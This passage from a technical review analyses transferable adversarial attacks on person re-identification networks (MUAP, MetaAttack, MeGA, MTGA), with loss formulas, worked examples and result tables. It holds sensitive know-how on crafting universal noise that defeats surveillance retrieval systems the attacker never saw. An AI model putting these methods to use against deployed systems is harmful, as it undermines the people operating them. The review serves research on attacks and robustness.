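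Other transfer tests on these newer networks use different tasks. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) tests CLIP encoders on tasks that include zero-shot classification and text-to-image retrieval. Pulfer and colleagues tested transfer between 18 foundation models on classification and segmentation, and found it moderate and inconsistent, even between different sizes of the same model.

Pulfer and colleagues also tested whether noise computed on a public model works on a fine-tuned copy, a setup similar to Li and colleagues' use of ImageNet weights. With noise from the original DINOv2, classification accuracy was 10.4% for a copy with only small adapters added, but 92.4% for one whose weights had all been fine-tuned. An attacker may therefore gain little from knowing which public model a heavily retrained system started from. However, the test used ten easily distinguished classes, and a retrieval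 ranking could be easier to disrupt than classification among them.

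## One perturbation for every pedestrian image, trained on average precision and smoothness

Universal noise for landmark models lost most of its effect when the target had a different backbone. In *Beyond Universal Person Re-ID Attack*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2019) aimed to remove this weakness in re-id. Their attack, MUAP ("more universal adversarial perturbation"), adds one fixed pattern to every pedestrian query. The pattern is trained with a loss that approximates average precision and a penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. They tested the loss with and without the penalty, so this is one of the few studies that help separate the effect of the objective from that of regularisation. The journal version is *Beyond Universal Person Re-Identification Attack* (2021).

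### An average precision with a gradient

Like the NDCG objective for landmarks, AP depends only on the order of the gallery, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

MUAP replaces the sorting with a histogram of distances. The embeddings have length 1, so every distance lies between 0 and 2. The method spaces b bin centres evenly over this range, at intervals of Δ = 2/(b − 1). A picture at distance d then contributes

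δ(d, k) = max(1 − |d − (k − 1)Δ| / Δ, 0)

to bin k. Each picture is therefore split between the two nearest centres, and its two shares add up to 1. If mₖ is the sum of the matches' shares in bin k, and nₖ the sum of all pictures' shares, the precision at bin k is

Pₖ = (m₁ + … + mₖ) / (n₁ + … + nₖ)

and the approximate AP is the sum of Pₖmₖ over all bins, divided by the number of matches.

Suppose there are five bins, with centres 0.5 apart, and a gallery of four pictures. The bin at 2.0 is empty.

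| | Distance | Bin at 0 | Bin at 0.5 | Bin at 1.0 | Bin at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-match | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Match | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Non-match | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Matches so far | | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Pictures so far | | 0.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Precision | | 1 | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.5 |

The approximate AP is (0.2 × 1 + 1.0 × 0.667 + 0.8 × 0.588) / 2 = 0.669. The true AP is 0.833, and the difference is large because five bins are coarse. If the nearest match moves from 0.40 to 0.45, the true AP does not change, but the approximate AP falls to 0.652. The attack backpropagates the gradient of the approximate AP through the network to the noise.

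Narrower bins give a better approximation but bring back some of the flatness. If every match is closer to the query than every non-match by more than two bin widths, no bin contains both kinds of picture. The precision is then 1 in every bin that contains a match, and small movements don't change it, so the query contributes no gradient to the AP loss at the start. Since all queries share the same noise, gradients from harder queries have to shape it first.

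The soft histogram comes from research on training retrieval networks, where the aim is to raise AP. Ding and colleagues use it to lower AP, with 800 pictures from the surrogate's training set in batches of 32. Each picture in a batch serves as the query, and the others form its gallery, so the "whole list" has only 31 entries during training. The update resembles the one for landmarks, with momentum and steps of fixed size. (The printed formula adds each step, which would raise the loss. An implementation has to subtract it.)

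### A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels

The complete loss is

L = L_AP + λ Σ (|∂ₓq′|² + |∂ᵧq′|²)

where L_AP is the approximate AP, q′ is the query with the noise added, and ∂ₓ and ∂ᵧ are the differences between horizontally and vertically neighbouring pixels. Ding and colleagues set λ to 10. The penalty resembles total variation, which engineers use to remove noise from photographs. It does not involve the surrogate at all, so they expect it to stop the noise from adapting too closely to one network.

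On a plain background, noise of +10, −10, +10 and −10 on four neighbouring pixels creates three differences of 20, and the sum of their squares gives a penalty of 1,200. Noise of +10, +10, −10 and −10 gives 400, and +10 on all four gives 0. All three patterns use the full noise limit, so the penalty makes the noise coarser without necessarily making it weaker.

The penalty applies to the attacked picture rather than to the noise alone, which has a less obvious consequence for a universal pattern. Let u be the noise and q̄ the average of the training pictures. For the squared penalty, the average over all training pictures equals

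constant + Σ (|∂ₓ(q̄ + u)|² + |∂ᵧ(q̄ + u)|²)

if clipping has no effect. This is smallest when the differences in u cancel those in q̄. Without the AP loss, the penalty would therefore turn the noise into a faint negative of the average pedestrian picture, as far as the noise limit allows. This fits the patterns that Ding and colleagues show, which have a silhouette like a human body in the centre. They also attribute the silhouette to edges that the training pictures have in common.

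They also tested penalising absolute differences instead of squared ones, on a different network at ε = 6. Without a penalty, the drop rate was 13.5%. It rose to 33.3% with the best setting for absolute differences and to 47.0% with the best for squared differences. Combining the two added almost nothing. They suspect that absolute differences allow isolated spikes in the noise, which transfer poorly.

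### What the loss adds and what the penalty adds

The main tests use ε = 10 and five backbones, all trained for re-id with the same recipe, BoT ("bag of tricks"). The backbones are ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16, SENet154 (a large network that reweights its feature channels for each image) and ShuffleNet (a very small network). The baseline is a universal version of the least-likely-class attack. The table shows mAP drop rates on DukeMTMC for noise from ResNet-50.

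| Loss | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | SENet154 | ShuffleNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class loss | 84.38% | 29.75% | 38.15% | 30.53% | 30.96% |
| AP loss | 98.49% | 33.61% | 49.40% | 21.89% | 30.31% |
| AP loss and penalty | 92.14% | 75.96% | 81.51% | 71.28% | 71.68% |

As before, an attack's strength on the surrogate is a poor predictor of how well it transfers. The AP loss nearly destroys the ranking on the surrogate, but on average it transfers hardly better than the class loss, and on SENet154 it does worse. Adding the penalty lowers the drop rate on the surrogate by six percentage points but more than doubles the average drop rate on the other networks.

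However, ResNet-50 is an unfavourable surrogate for the AP loss. The next table averages the drop rates over the four architectures other than the surrogate's.

| Surrogate | Duke, class loss | Duke, AP loss | Duke, AP and penalty | Market, class loss | Market, AP loss | Market, AP and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32% | 34% | 75% | 42% | 43% | 91% |
| DenseNet-121 | 49% | 72% | 81% | 42% | 63% | 87% |
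| VGG-16 | 33% | 41% | 82% | 22% | 26% | 89% |
| SENet154 | 49% | 77% | 83% | 34% | 61% | 84% |
| ShuffleNet | 16% | 12% | 82% | 13% | 24% | 79% |

With DenseNet-121 or SENet154 as the surrogate, the AP loss alone improves transfer by 21 to 28 points over the class loss. On DukeMTMC, the penalty then adds only nine points for DenseNet-121 and six for SENet154. It weakens the attack in one case, where noise from DenseNet-121 removes 89.89% of ResNet-50's mAP without the penalty and 84.55% with it.

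The average transferred drop rate in mAP is 33% with the class loss, 45% with the AP loss and 83% with the AP loss and penalty, over both datasets and all five surrogates. Switching from the class loss to the AP loss accounts for about a quarter of the gain, and adding the penalty accounts for the rest. Rank-1 shows the same pattern. On DukeMTMC, its average drop rates on other architectures are 30%, 43% and 78%, slightly below those for mAP.

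This split depends on the order in which the parts were added, because Ding and colleagues did not test the class loss with the smoothness penalty. If that combination also reached about 80%, the choice of objective would hardly matter once the noise is smooth. Testing a feature-pushing loss with the penalty would also be useful.

Ding and colleagues' comparison with eight earlier attacks does not settle this either. It includes universal versions of the mis-ranking and opposite-direction attacks, as well as the landmark attack by Li and colleagues. Most of the earlier attacks do well on the surrogate, but MUAP transfers much better. Ding and colleagues adapted each single-image attack by using its objective in place of MUAP's, so these versions presumably lacked the smoothness penalty. MUAP's advantage may therefore come mainly from that penalty. Bian and colleagues later retested MUAP and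 reported weaker scores.

### Changing the dataset as well

To test transfer between datasets, Ding and colleagues computed the noise with surrogates and images from MSMT17, then attacked networks trained and tested on DukeMTMC or Market-1501. The table shows the average mAP drop rates.

| Target | Class loss | AP loss | AP loss and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DukeMTMC, surrogate's architecture | 52% | 64% | 89% |
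| DukeMTMC, other architectures | 28% | 32% | 82% |
| Market-1501, surrogate's architecture | 53% | 77% | 90% |
| Market-1501, other architectures | 27% | 37% | 83% |

Without the penalty, changing the architecture as well as the dataset halves the effect of the AP loss. With the penalty, the same change reduces it by only about seven points. The AP loss alone also does worse than the class loss in some of these tests. On DukeMTMC, for example, noise from ResNet-50 with the AP loss has an average drop rate of 23% on other architectures, compared with 28% with the class loss.

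Smooth noise from MSMT17 is about as harmful to other architectures as smooth noise from the target's own dataset. On DukeMTMC, the average drop rate is 82% with MSMT17 noise and 81% with DukeMTMC noise. On Market-1501, it is 83% with MSMT17 noise and 86% with Market-1501 noise. An attacker who uses the penalty therefore seems to lose little by not having the target's training data. However, all three datasets contain similar pedestrian crops, so the result may not extend to very different cameras.

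The penalty has its largest effect on noise trained with ShuffleNet. With the AP loss alone, ShuffleNet's MSMT17 noise removes 90% of the mAP of a ShuffleNet trained on DukeMTMC, but only about 9% on average for other architectures. Ding and colleagues suggest that ShuffleNet's small size helps its noise transfer between datasets, while its unusual operations prevent transfer to other architectures. Adding the penalty raises the average for other architectures to 87%.

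### Other re-id systems and video

Ding and colleagues also tested noise from a BoT surrogate on six other re-id systems, all on DukeMTMC. The last column gives the result for noise computed on the target system itself.

| Target | Clean mAP | After transfer | After white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignedReID++ | 72.86 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| PCB | 74.27 | 4.68 | 0.84 |
| MGN | 78.52 | 9.37 | 0.82 |
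| SA-reID | 70.23 | 10.38 | 6.46 |
| st-ReID | 83.72 | 10.51 | 1.17 |
| HACNN | 63.23 | 13.82 | 10.65 |

These are drop rates of 78% to 99%, including the rate for st-ReID, which also uses the time and place of each recording. Noise on the image cannot change that information. However, the test may be easier than it looks. *Benchmarks for Corruption Invariant Person Re-identification* (Chen, Wang and Zheng, 2021) lists AlignedReID++, PCB and MGN as systems with a ResNet-50 backbone. If the surrogate had one too, these three systems differed from it in how they use the features but not in the backbone.

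Transfer was weaker on video. The MARS dataset contains about 20,000 short sequences of 1,261 people, and the networks tested on it average the features of all frames in a sequence. The attack adds the same pattern to every frame, so averaging should not cancel it. On the surrogates themselves, drop rates with the penalty were between 90% and 99%. On other architectures, the average drop rate was 32% with the AP loss alone and 61% with the penalty, well below the 81% and 86% on still pictures. The penalty also made the attack slightly stronger on all five surrogates, so it can improve transfer without weakening the white-box attack.

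In *Polynomial universal adversarial perturbations for person re-identification*, the same team (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2020) argues that adding one constant picture to every image greatly limits an attack's power, and extends the perturbation to a polynomial form to make the attack stronger.

### Targets that suffer more than the surrogate

On Market-1501, smooth noise computed on ResNet-50 removes 93.16% of ResNet-50's mAP and 97.10% of SENet154's, although an attack normally works best on the network it was computed on. The MSMT17 tests include seven more cases in which smooth noise does more damage to a different architecture than to the surrogate's own, all with noise from ResNet-50 or ShuffleNet.

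Adding the penalty also changes SENet154 from the most resistant target on Market-1501 to the most vulnerable. Noise from the other architectures causes an average drop rate of 25% on SENet154 under the AP loss alone, and 92% with the penalty. Overfitting of the noise to its surrogate could explain the 25%, but not why SENet154 becomes more vulnerable than every other target.

A low clean score may be part of the reason, as it probably was for CUHK03 under the mis-ranking attack. SENet154 has the lowest clean mAP of the five networks on Market-1501 (74.2), and the two with the highest clean mAP, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, lose the least to transferred smooth noise (81% each). This pattern does not hold in the video test, where SeResNet50 has the lowest clean score but is the most resistant target.

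The architecture does not explain SENet154's weakness on Market-1501 either, because on DukeMTMC it is the most resistant of the five networks to transferred smooth noise, although only by about a point. The weakness therefore seems specific to the network trained on Market-1501. How much a smooth pattern hurts retrieval depends partly on the target network, regardless of where the pattern came from.

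### Whether smooth noise is an ordinary corruption

If the surrogate's architecture and training data matter so little, the pattern may be a disturbance that any re-id network handles badly, like fog or a dirty lens. In that case, the AP loss would contribute little to the transfer. A random smooth pattern at the same noise limit would test this, but Ding and colleagues did not include one among the eight attacks they compared with MUAP.

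Research on classifiers shows why this control matters. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) added two computer-graphics textures to 5,000 ImageNet pictures at ε = 16. The textures were Perlin noise, which forms winding bands, and Gabor noise, which forms overlapping stripes. A few random settings determine each pattern, without gradients from any network. The control noise set each pixel value to +16 or −16 at random.

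The classifier Inception v3 mislabelled 22.3% of the clean pictures, 27.0% with a typical pattern of random pixel noise, 49.1% with a typical Gabor pattern and 57.7% with a typical Perlin pattern. The strongest Perlin pattern raised the error to 73.2%. The same kind of pattern worked across networks, with correlations of at least 0.80 between their error rates. Random pixel noise is therefore too weak a control for a structured pattern. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) reports that Simplex and Worley noise also fool classifiers as universal perturbations.

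A high drop rate on an unknown network is not by itself evidence of a well-aimed attack, because re-id networks are also sensitive to ordinary disturbances. Chen and colleagues applied one of 20 corruptions, such as blur, rain or compression, to each query, choosing the corruption at random and applying it at one of five strengths. The mAP of a ResNet-50 trained with the BoT recipe fell from 85.1 to 26.9 on Market-1501, a drop rate of 68%. In tests by Ding and colleagues, a ResNet-50 with almost the same clean score had a drop rate of 81% under smooth noise trained on other architectures. The two results are not equivalent, since the corruptions are often plainly visible and are not limited to a change of 10 per pixel.

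The attack also appears to depend partly on the surrogate, since a purely generic corruption would work equally well on other architectures. The average drop rate of smooth noise is 94% on the surrogate and 81% on other architectures for DukeMTMC, and 97% and 86% for Market-1501. Chen and colleagues also found no general weakness in the design behind SENet154, as adding its channel reweighting to a ResNet-101 reduced the drop rate on corrupted queries from 58% to 49%.

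MUAP most likely combines a generic effect of coarse patterns with an optimised one, in unknown proportions. One way to measure them would be to turn the finished pattern upside down, which keeps its strength and smoothness but destroys its alignment with the pedestrian. Another would be to train noise with the smoothness penalty alone and measure how much damage the resulting faint negative of the average pedestrian does.

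### Colour and image frequency

A picture's low frequencies are gradual changes, such as the colour of a coat or the brightness of a scene, and its high frequencies are fine detail, such as the weave of a fabric. The smoothness penalty shifts the noise towards low frequencies, but research on classifiers gives no simple answer on whether networks are especially vulnerable to low-frequency noise. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* that attacks have gained strength from both low and high frequencies. Co and colleagues found that Gabor patterns did more damage with wide stripes, but Perlin patterns generally did more with thin bands.

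The clearest test for re-id is in *IntensPure*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues. They divided Market-1501 pictures into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and described each block with 64 frequency coefficients. Then they replaced the clean coefficients with those of the attacked picture, from the highest frequency to the lowest. Replacing the first 58 had little effect on Rank-1, but replacing the last six reduced it sharply. The six low-frequency coefficients were therefore necessary for most of the damage, but they may not be sufficient, because the other 58 had already been replaced.

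Gong and colleagues observed that existing attacks on distances tend to confuse the network about the colours of clothes and bags. So their variant of the self-metric attack, the local transformation attack, uses grey rectangles instead of random noise, although its white-box advantage was small.

One defence tested in the paper shrinks the attacked picture from 256 by 128 pixels to 110 by 50 and then enlarges it again, which removes much of the finest detail. On Market-1501, with re-ranking, this raised mAP only from 16.1 to 27.5, compared with 84.7 without an attack. The attack still removed about two thirds of the clean mAP, so most of the damage does not depend on the finest detail.

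The evidence on colour is mixed. Gong and colleagues trained a network on pictures that mixed colour channels with grey and sketched versions, so that it would rely less on colour. This alone raised Rank-1 under the self-metric attack only from 17.6% to 18.0%. Adding further changes to the training pictures, some limited to small regions, raised it to 58.4%. Against the colour-based attack, the same network reached only 25.2%. The improvement may come more from the variety of the training pictures than from relying less on colour.

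Tests with ordinary corruptions also suggest that colour and contrast matter. Chen and colleagues tested each type separately on a network they had made more robust, corrupting both the queries and the gallery. The network's mAP was 84.0 on clean images. It fell to 18.4 with changes in saturation, 19.3 with reduced contrast and 24.8 with fog, but only to 52.2 with Gaussian blur, which removes high frequencies. But Gaussian noise, which is mostly fine-grained, also reduced mAP sharply, to 31.4.

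Sattar, Bukhari and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial AI through Frequency-Domain Imperceptible Attack on Person Re-Identification*, compute the noise on frequencies directly. They take the gradient of a triplet loss and transform it and the picture into frequencies. They then change selected frequencies in the gradient's direction and turn the result back into a picture. Their five versions select different parts:

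- all frequencies of a Fourier transform
- some of the detail bands of a wavelet transform, which separates an image into coarse content and fine edges
- the 64 lowest frequencies of a cosine transform in each colour channel
- ten random blocks of cosine frequencies
- only the phase, which determines where structures appear in the picture

On Market-1501, the Fourier version did the most damage to a ResNet-50, lowering Rank-1 from 91.42% to 7.36%. Sattar and colleagues attribute this to its effect on texture throughout the image. The low-frequency version was also among their three strongest, so an attack can do considerable damage without changing fine detail. But they used a different strength for each version, with a high one for the low-frequency version because it changes so few values, so the scores do not show which frequencies are most vulnerable at equal strength.

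Sattar and colleagues also tested noise from the ResNet-50 on a DenseNet-121 and an HRNet, a network that keeps high-resolution features throughout. The noise lowered the scores of both, but they describe the attack as comparatively limited without access to the target model. Working with frequencies evidently does not guarantee strong transfer. They did not compare their method with MUAP's smoothness penalty.

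The five backbones in MUAP's main tests are all convolutional, so its results may not carry over to transformers. *PHA* (2023) reports that transformers preserve high-frequency details, such as clothing texture, less well than convolutional re-id networks do. Fine-grained noise might then lose more of its effect on a transformer than coarse noise would, making smoothness more important for transfer. But Chen and colleagues found that transformers are generally more robust to corruptions, including many coarse ones.

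Smooth noise may also be easier to see. Ding and colleagues argue that their penalty hides the noise near contours, where people notice small changes less. Co and colleagues point out that low-frequency patterns look more conspicuous than high-frequency ones at the same noise limit. Two attacks at ε = 10 can therefore differ in visibility, and an attacker who uses smoother noise to improve transfer may also make the attack easier to notice.

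## Training the attack on simulated changes of dataset and model

MUAP's smoothness penalty improves transfer without using information about other networks or datasets. Meta-learning instead trains the attack to transfer. The attacker updates the noise, or a generator, on one dataset or network, tests the result on another, and uses the test error to correct the update. An attack trained to work under many such changes may also work on a network and images that the attacker never had.

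### A universal pattern tested on synthetic pedestrians

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to universal noise in *Learning to Attack Real-World Models for Person Re-identification*. Their attack, MetaAttack, repeats three steps to find one noise pattern δ for all queries.

1. *Meta-train*: add δ to a batch of real pictures and compute the gradient of the attack loss, L₁. A step of size α against the sign s of the running gradient gives a temporary pattern, δ′ = δ − αs.
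2. *Meta-test*: add δ′ to a batch from a second dataset and compute the loss there, L₂(δ′). Despite its name, this step is part of the training.
3. *Update*: discard δ′ and change the original δ so as to lower L₁(δ) + L₂(δ′).

For a small step,

L₂(δ − αs) ≈ L₂(δ) − α s·∇L₂(δ)

Pooling the two datasets would minimise L₁(δ) + L₂(δ). Meta-learning adds the last term, which favours patterns where a step that lowers the loss on the first dataset also lowers it on the second. Suppose the noise has only two values and s is (1, 1). If the gradient on the second dataset is (3, −3), the dot product is 0 and the step does not reduce the loss there. If the gradient is (3, 1), the dot product is 4 and the loss on the second dataset falls by about 4α.

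The loss combines a pair-wise term on clusters of embeddings, like that of Li and colleagues, with a term that moves the query from the nearest cluster centre towards the second nearest. The second dataset is PersonX, a collection of computer-generated pedestrians with controlled pose, viewpoint, lighting and background. The version used here has 39,852 pictures of 410 people. Yang and colleagues chose it because every real dataset has its own biases, which the noise could pick up.

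At ε = 8, MetaAttack's noise from DukeMTMC reduced the mAP of IDE, a plain ResNet-50 trained to classify people, from 78.2 to 4.9 on Market-1501. The universal noise of Li and colleagues reduced it to 8.2, and the mis-ranking generator to 28.2. PCB was more resistant. Its mAP fell from 76.7 to 19.5 with MetaAttack, 21.6 with the noise of Li and colleagues, and 48.1 with the mis-ranking generator. In each case the surrogate had the same architecture as the target.

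### Extra data or meta-learning?

MetaAttack uses a second dataset that the competing methods don't, so its advantage could come from the extra images. Yang, Weng and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Robust Person Re-identification by Defending Against Universal Attackers*, an extended version of the work. Universal noise computed on Market-1501 alone lowered an IDE network's mAP on DukeMTMC from 66.7 to 13.9. The table shows the remaining mAP when they added a second dataset, either by pooling it with the first or by using it for the meta-test step.

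| Second dataset | Pooled | Meta-test |
|---|---|---|
| MSMT17 (real) | 12.7 | 6.8 |
| PersonX (synthetic) | 12.5 | 5.5 |
| RandPerson (synthetic) | 13.9 | 8.2 |
| UnrealPerson (synthetic) | 11.9 | 7.1 |

Pooling improved the attack by two points at most, while meta-learning with the same pictures cut the remaining mAP by 40% to 56%. This is good evidence that the training scheme itself helps the noise transfer across datasets. The effect was smaller in the 2021 experiments, where noise trained on DukeMTMC alone had already reduced an IDE network's mAP on MSMT17 from 42.3 to 5.6. Adding PersonX lowered it to 4.6 with pooling and to 3.5 with meta-learning.

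The strength of the attack depends on the choice of second dataset, and a larger one is not necessarily better. UnrealPerson has 120,000 pictures, three times as many as PersonX, but produced a weaker attack. Yang and colleagues credit the balanced viewpoints in PersonX. They also tried DeepChange, a real dataset in which people change their clothes, with a stronger attack that also alters colours. When transferred from Market-1501 to DukeMTMC, this attack left an mAP of 2.4 with PersonX as the meta-test set and 13.7 with DeepChange. It left 11.4 without a second dataset or meta-learning, so meta-learning with DeepChange weakened the attack.

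MetaAttack uses the same surrogate in both steps, so it simulates a change of dataset but not of network, and the benefit of meta-learning does not always carry over to a different network. In four tests with IDE as the surrogate and PCB as the target, meta-learning made the additive noise slightly weaker every time. With DukeMTMC as both source and target, for example, it raised PCB's mAP under attack from 45.2 to 49.9. With PCB as the surrogate and IDE as the target, meta-learning made the noise stronger in all four tests. However, IDE and PCB both have a ResNet-50 backbone, so switching between them is a fairly mild change of model.

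Yang and colleagues trained a function that shifts each colour by up to 8 per channel, in the same way for every picture, to imitate the differences between cameras. It transferred better than additive noise when both the dataset and the model changed, from IDE on Market-1501 to PCB on DukeMTMC. The colour function left an mAP of 13.6, compared with 51.7 for additive noise. Combining the two within the same limit left 17.0. Additive noise was stronger when only the dataset changed and the model stayed IDE, so the two kinds of perturbation complement each other.

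### A generator trained the same way

*Meta Generative Attack on Person Reidentification* (Subramanyam, 2023) uses meta-learning to train a generator with a mis-ranking loss. In this attack, MeGA, an inner update changes the generator and its discriminator on Market-1501, and an outer update then changes the generator on MSMT17. The surrogate again stays the same. The table shows mAP on DukeMTMC at ε = 16, before any attack and after attacks trained with and without the outer update.

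| Surrogate | Target | Clean | Mis-ranking loss only | With meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 58.9 | 17.96 | 5.80 |
| ResNet-50 | MLFN | 63.2 | 18.25 | 6.15 |
| ResNet-50 | HACNN | 63.2 | 42.75 | 43.12 |
| AlignedReID | AlignedReID | 67.81 | 16.04 | 4.69 |
| AlignedReID | PCB | 69.94 | 13.35 | 11.10 |
| AlignedReID | HACNN | 63.2 | 15.94 | 5.40 |

Meta-learning cut the remaining mAP by about two thirds in four of the six cases. Some of this improvement may come from the extra pictures in MSMT17, because Subramanyam did not train a generator on the two datasets pooled. The clear failure is HACNN with a ResNet-50 surrogate. Subramanyam attributes it to the simplicity of ResNet-50 and to the different building blocks in HACNN. That can't be the whole explanation, because AlignedReID normally has a ResNet-50 backbone too, and noise from AlignedReID worked very well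 on HACNN.

MeGA also masks the picture before the generator receives it. The mask is meant to dim the pixels that matter most to the surrogate, so that the generator relies on pixels that other networks may also use. It multiplies each pixel value by 1 − sigmoid(|g|), where g is the gradient of a triplet loss at that pixel. The sigmoid of a non-negative number is at least 0.5, so this at least halves every pixel value, and if the gradients are small, it darkens the whole picture almost evenly. The mask had a modest effect. With AlignedReID as the surrogate, adding the mask to meta-learning lowered HACNN's mAP on DukeMTMC from 5.40 to 4.73 but raised AlignedReID's from 4.69 to 7.70.

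Subramanyam compared MeGA with MetaAttack at ε = 8, using noise from Market-1501 against PCB on DukeMTMC. MetaAttack reduced mAP to 26.9, while MeGA reduced it to 22.91 with the synthetic PersonX as the second dataset and to 18.01 with MSMT17. Real pictures therefore worked better than synthetic ones for this generator, whereas the reverse was true for universal noise. Synthetic data also seem to suit the mis-ranking generator poorly. When Yang and colleagues added PersonX to that generator's training pictures, IDE's mAP under attack rose from 28.2 to 38.5 in the test from DukeMTMC to Market-1501.

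### Changing the network as well

The Meta Transferable Generative Attack (MTGA) by Bian and colleagues changes both the dataset and the network during training. The attacker has three surrogate models, all trained on DukeMTMC. IDE represents networks that describe the whole body, PCB represents those that describe its parts, and a vision transformer (ViT) represents those that use attention. The images used to train the attack come from DukeMTMC, CUHK03 and MSMT17.

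1. Draw two different surrogates and two batches from different datasets.
2. Update a copy of the generator on the first surrogate and the first batch.
3. Use the updated copy to perturb the second batch, erase part of the noise, and compute the loss on the second surrogate with altered normalisation.

Three surrogates and three datasets give 36 possible tasks. After every five tasks, MTGA averages their test losses and updates the original generator to lower that average. Unlike MetaAttack, it leaves the loss from the first update out of this final step.

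The generator and discriminator have the same design as in the mis-ranking attack, but the loss does not involve any ranking. It is

−‖f(x̃) − f(x)‖

where f(x) and f(x̃) are the surrogate's embeddings of the clean and the perturbed query. This is plain feature pushing, without identity labels, matches or non-matches. The zero gradient at the clean query is not a problem here, because an untrained generator already produces some noise. The discriminator adds its own loss, as in UAA-GAN.

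*Perturbation random erasing* deals with the small number of surrogates. Different networks rely on different parts of a picture, and a generator could succeed in training by attacking only the parts that its three surrogates use. Before the test, MTGA therefore divides the noise into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 128 blocks for a picture of 256 by 128 pixels. With a probability of 80%, it sets a random fifth of the blocks to zero. The generator then has to spread its damage over the picture, because it cannot depend on any one block.

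*Normalisation mixing* imitates networks trained on other datasets. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each feature value v as

γ(v − μ)/σ + β

The mean μ and spread σ come from the training pictures and stay fixed after training, as do γ and β. MTGA also computes the mean and spread that the first batch's dataset produces in the second surrogate. It then mixes the two sets of values:

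μ_mix = λμ + (1 − λ)μ_other, σ_mix = λσ + (1 − λ)σ_other

The weight λ is random, averages 0.5 and usually lies between 0.35 and 0.65. Suppose μ is 1, μ_other is 3, both spreads are 2, γ is 1 and β is 0. A feature value of 3 normally becomes 1. At λ = 0.5 the mixed mean is 2, so the same value becomes 0.5. This changes the picture's embedding without changing the network's weights.

Mixing the averages takes less computation than training a surrogate on other data, but it is only a partial substitute, since a network trained on MSMT17 would also have different weights. When DukeMTMC supplies the first batch, the two sets of averages should be nearly the same, because all three surrogates learned from DukeMTMC. Standard vision transformers use layer normalisation, which stores no dataset averages, so the mixing can affect the ViT only if it has an added batch-normalisation layer.

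### Six kinds of transfer test

The table lists the six settings that Bian and colleagues used. The queries come from DukeMTMC, Market-1501 or VIPeR, which is a small, older pedestrian dataset. No training images came from Market-1501 or VIPeR.

| Setting | Queries | Target architectures | Targets trained on | Average clean mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-dataset | Market-1501 | the three surrogates' | Market-1501 | 77.6 |
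| Cross-dataset and test | VIPeR | the three surrogates' | Market-1501 | 38.0 |
| Cross-model | DukeMTMC | eight others | DukeMTMC | 65.0 |
| Cross-model and test | DukeMTMC | eight others | Market-1501 | 21.6 |
| Cross-model and dataset | Market-1501 | eight others | Market-1501 | 76.7 |
| Cross-model, dataset and test | VIPeR | eight others | Market-1501 | 38.0 |

The eight other targets are BoT, LSRO, MuDeep, AlignedReID, MGN, HACNN and two transformers, TransReID and PAT. They cover four backbone families, a much wider range than in earlier tests. However, a "cross-model" test does not always involve a new backbone, since BoT uses a ResNet, as do two of the surrogates.

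The common test conditions are as valuable as the new attack. Bian and colleagues retrained earlier attacks with IDE as the only surrogate and DukeMTMC as the source, and tested them all at ε = 8. They used only MetaAttack's additive noise, without its colour function. The table gives the mDR over the eight targets, in per cent.

| Setting | MetaAttack | Mis-ranking | MUAP | MTGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
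| Cross-model | 24.6 | 73.1 | 69.4 | 88.2 |
| Cross-model and test | 15.7 | 37.0 | 40.3 | 59.7 |
| Cross-model and dataset | 22.3 | 43.8 | 48.1 | 69.6 |
| Cross-model, dataset and test | 13.9 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 51.3 |

MTGA leads in every row, and the mis-ranking attack and MUAP have similar results. PDCL-Attack, which uses an image-text model, was the strongest single-surrogate attack in two of these settings, with 50.2% in the "cross-model and test" setting and 49.5% in the "cross-model and dataset" setting.

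MetaAttack's results confirm that its noise is specific to an architecture. Against another IDE network, trained on Market-1501, it reduced mAP from 75.5 to 4.2, while MTGA reduced it to 10.8. Against LSRO, which has a DenseNet backbone, MetaAttack reduced mAP on the same dataset only from 77.2 to 68.6, while MTGA reduced it to 14.2. An attacker who knows the target's architecture may therefore do better with noise specialised for it than with a general attack.

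### What the target's training data change

The "cross-model" and "cross-model and test" settings use the same perturbed DukeMTMC queries, gallery and eight architectures. They differ only in the target's training data, so comparing them directly tests the effect of that data, which the mis-ranking experiments did not do. Training the target on Market-1501 instead of DukeMTMC substantially lowers the drop rate, from 88.2% to 59.7% for MTGA and from 73.1% to 37.0% for the mis-ranking attack.

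The networks trained on Market-1501 have the lower drop rate, but their mAP after an attack is not consistently higher. MTGA leaves them with an average mAP of 8.7, compared with 7.7 for the networks trained on DukeMTMC, while the mis-ranking attack leaves them with 13.6, compared with 17.5. The networks trained on Market-1501 rank DukeMTMC pictures badly even without an attack, so the noise has less mAP to remove. The matches they still find are probably the easiest ones, such as pictures from a similar angle, and these may be hard to displace. A low drop rate in a cross-test setting is therefore weak evidence of resistance.

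### Giving the rivals the same resources

The main comparison is uneven because the earlier attacks used one surrogate and one dataset, while MTGA used three of each. Bian and colleagues also trained the earlier attacks, and a version of MTGA without meta-learning, on all three surrogates and datasets together. The table shows the mDR of these pooled versions and of the full MTGA.

| Setting | Mis-ranking, pooled | MUAP, pooled | MTGA, pooled | MTGA |
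|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-dataset | 56.1 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 67.9 |
| Cross-dataset and test | 36.2 | 40.2 | 40.3 | 44.7 |
| Cross-model | 85.2 | 74.6 | 85.5 | 88.2 |
| Cross-model and test | 52.3 | 54.4 | 55.1 | 59.7 |
| Cross-model and dataset | 59.1 | 62.0 | 64.0 | 69.6 |
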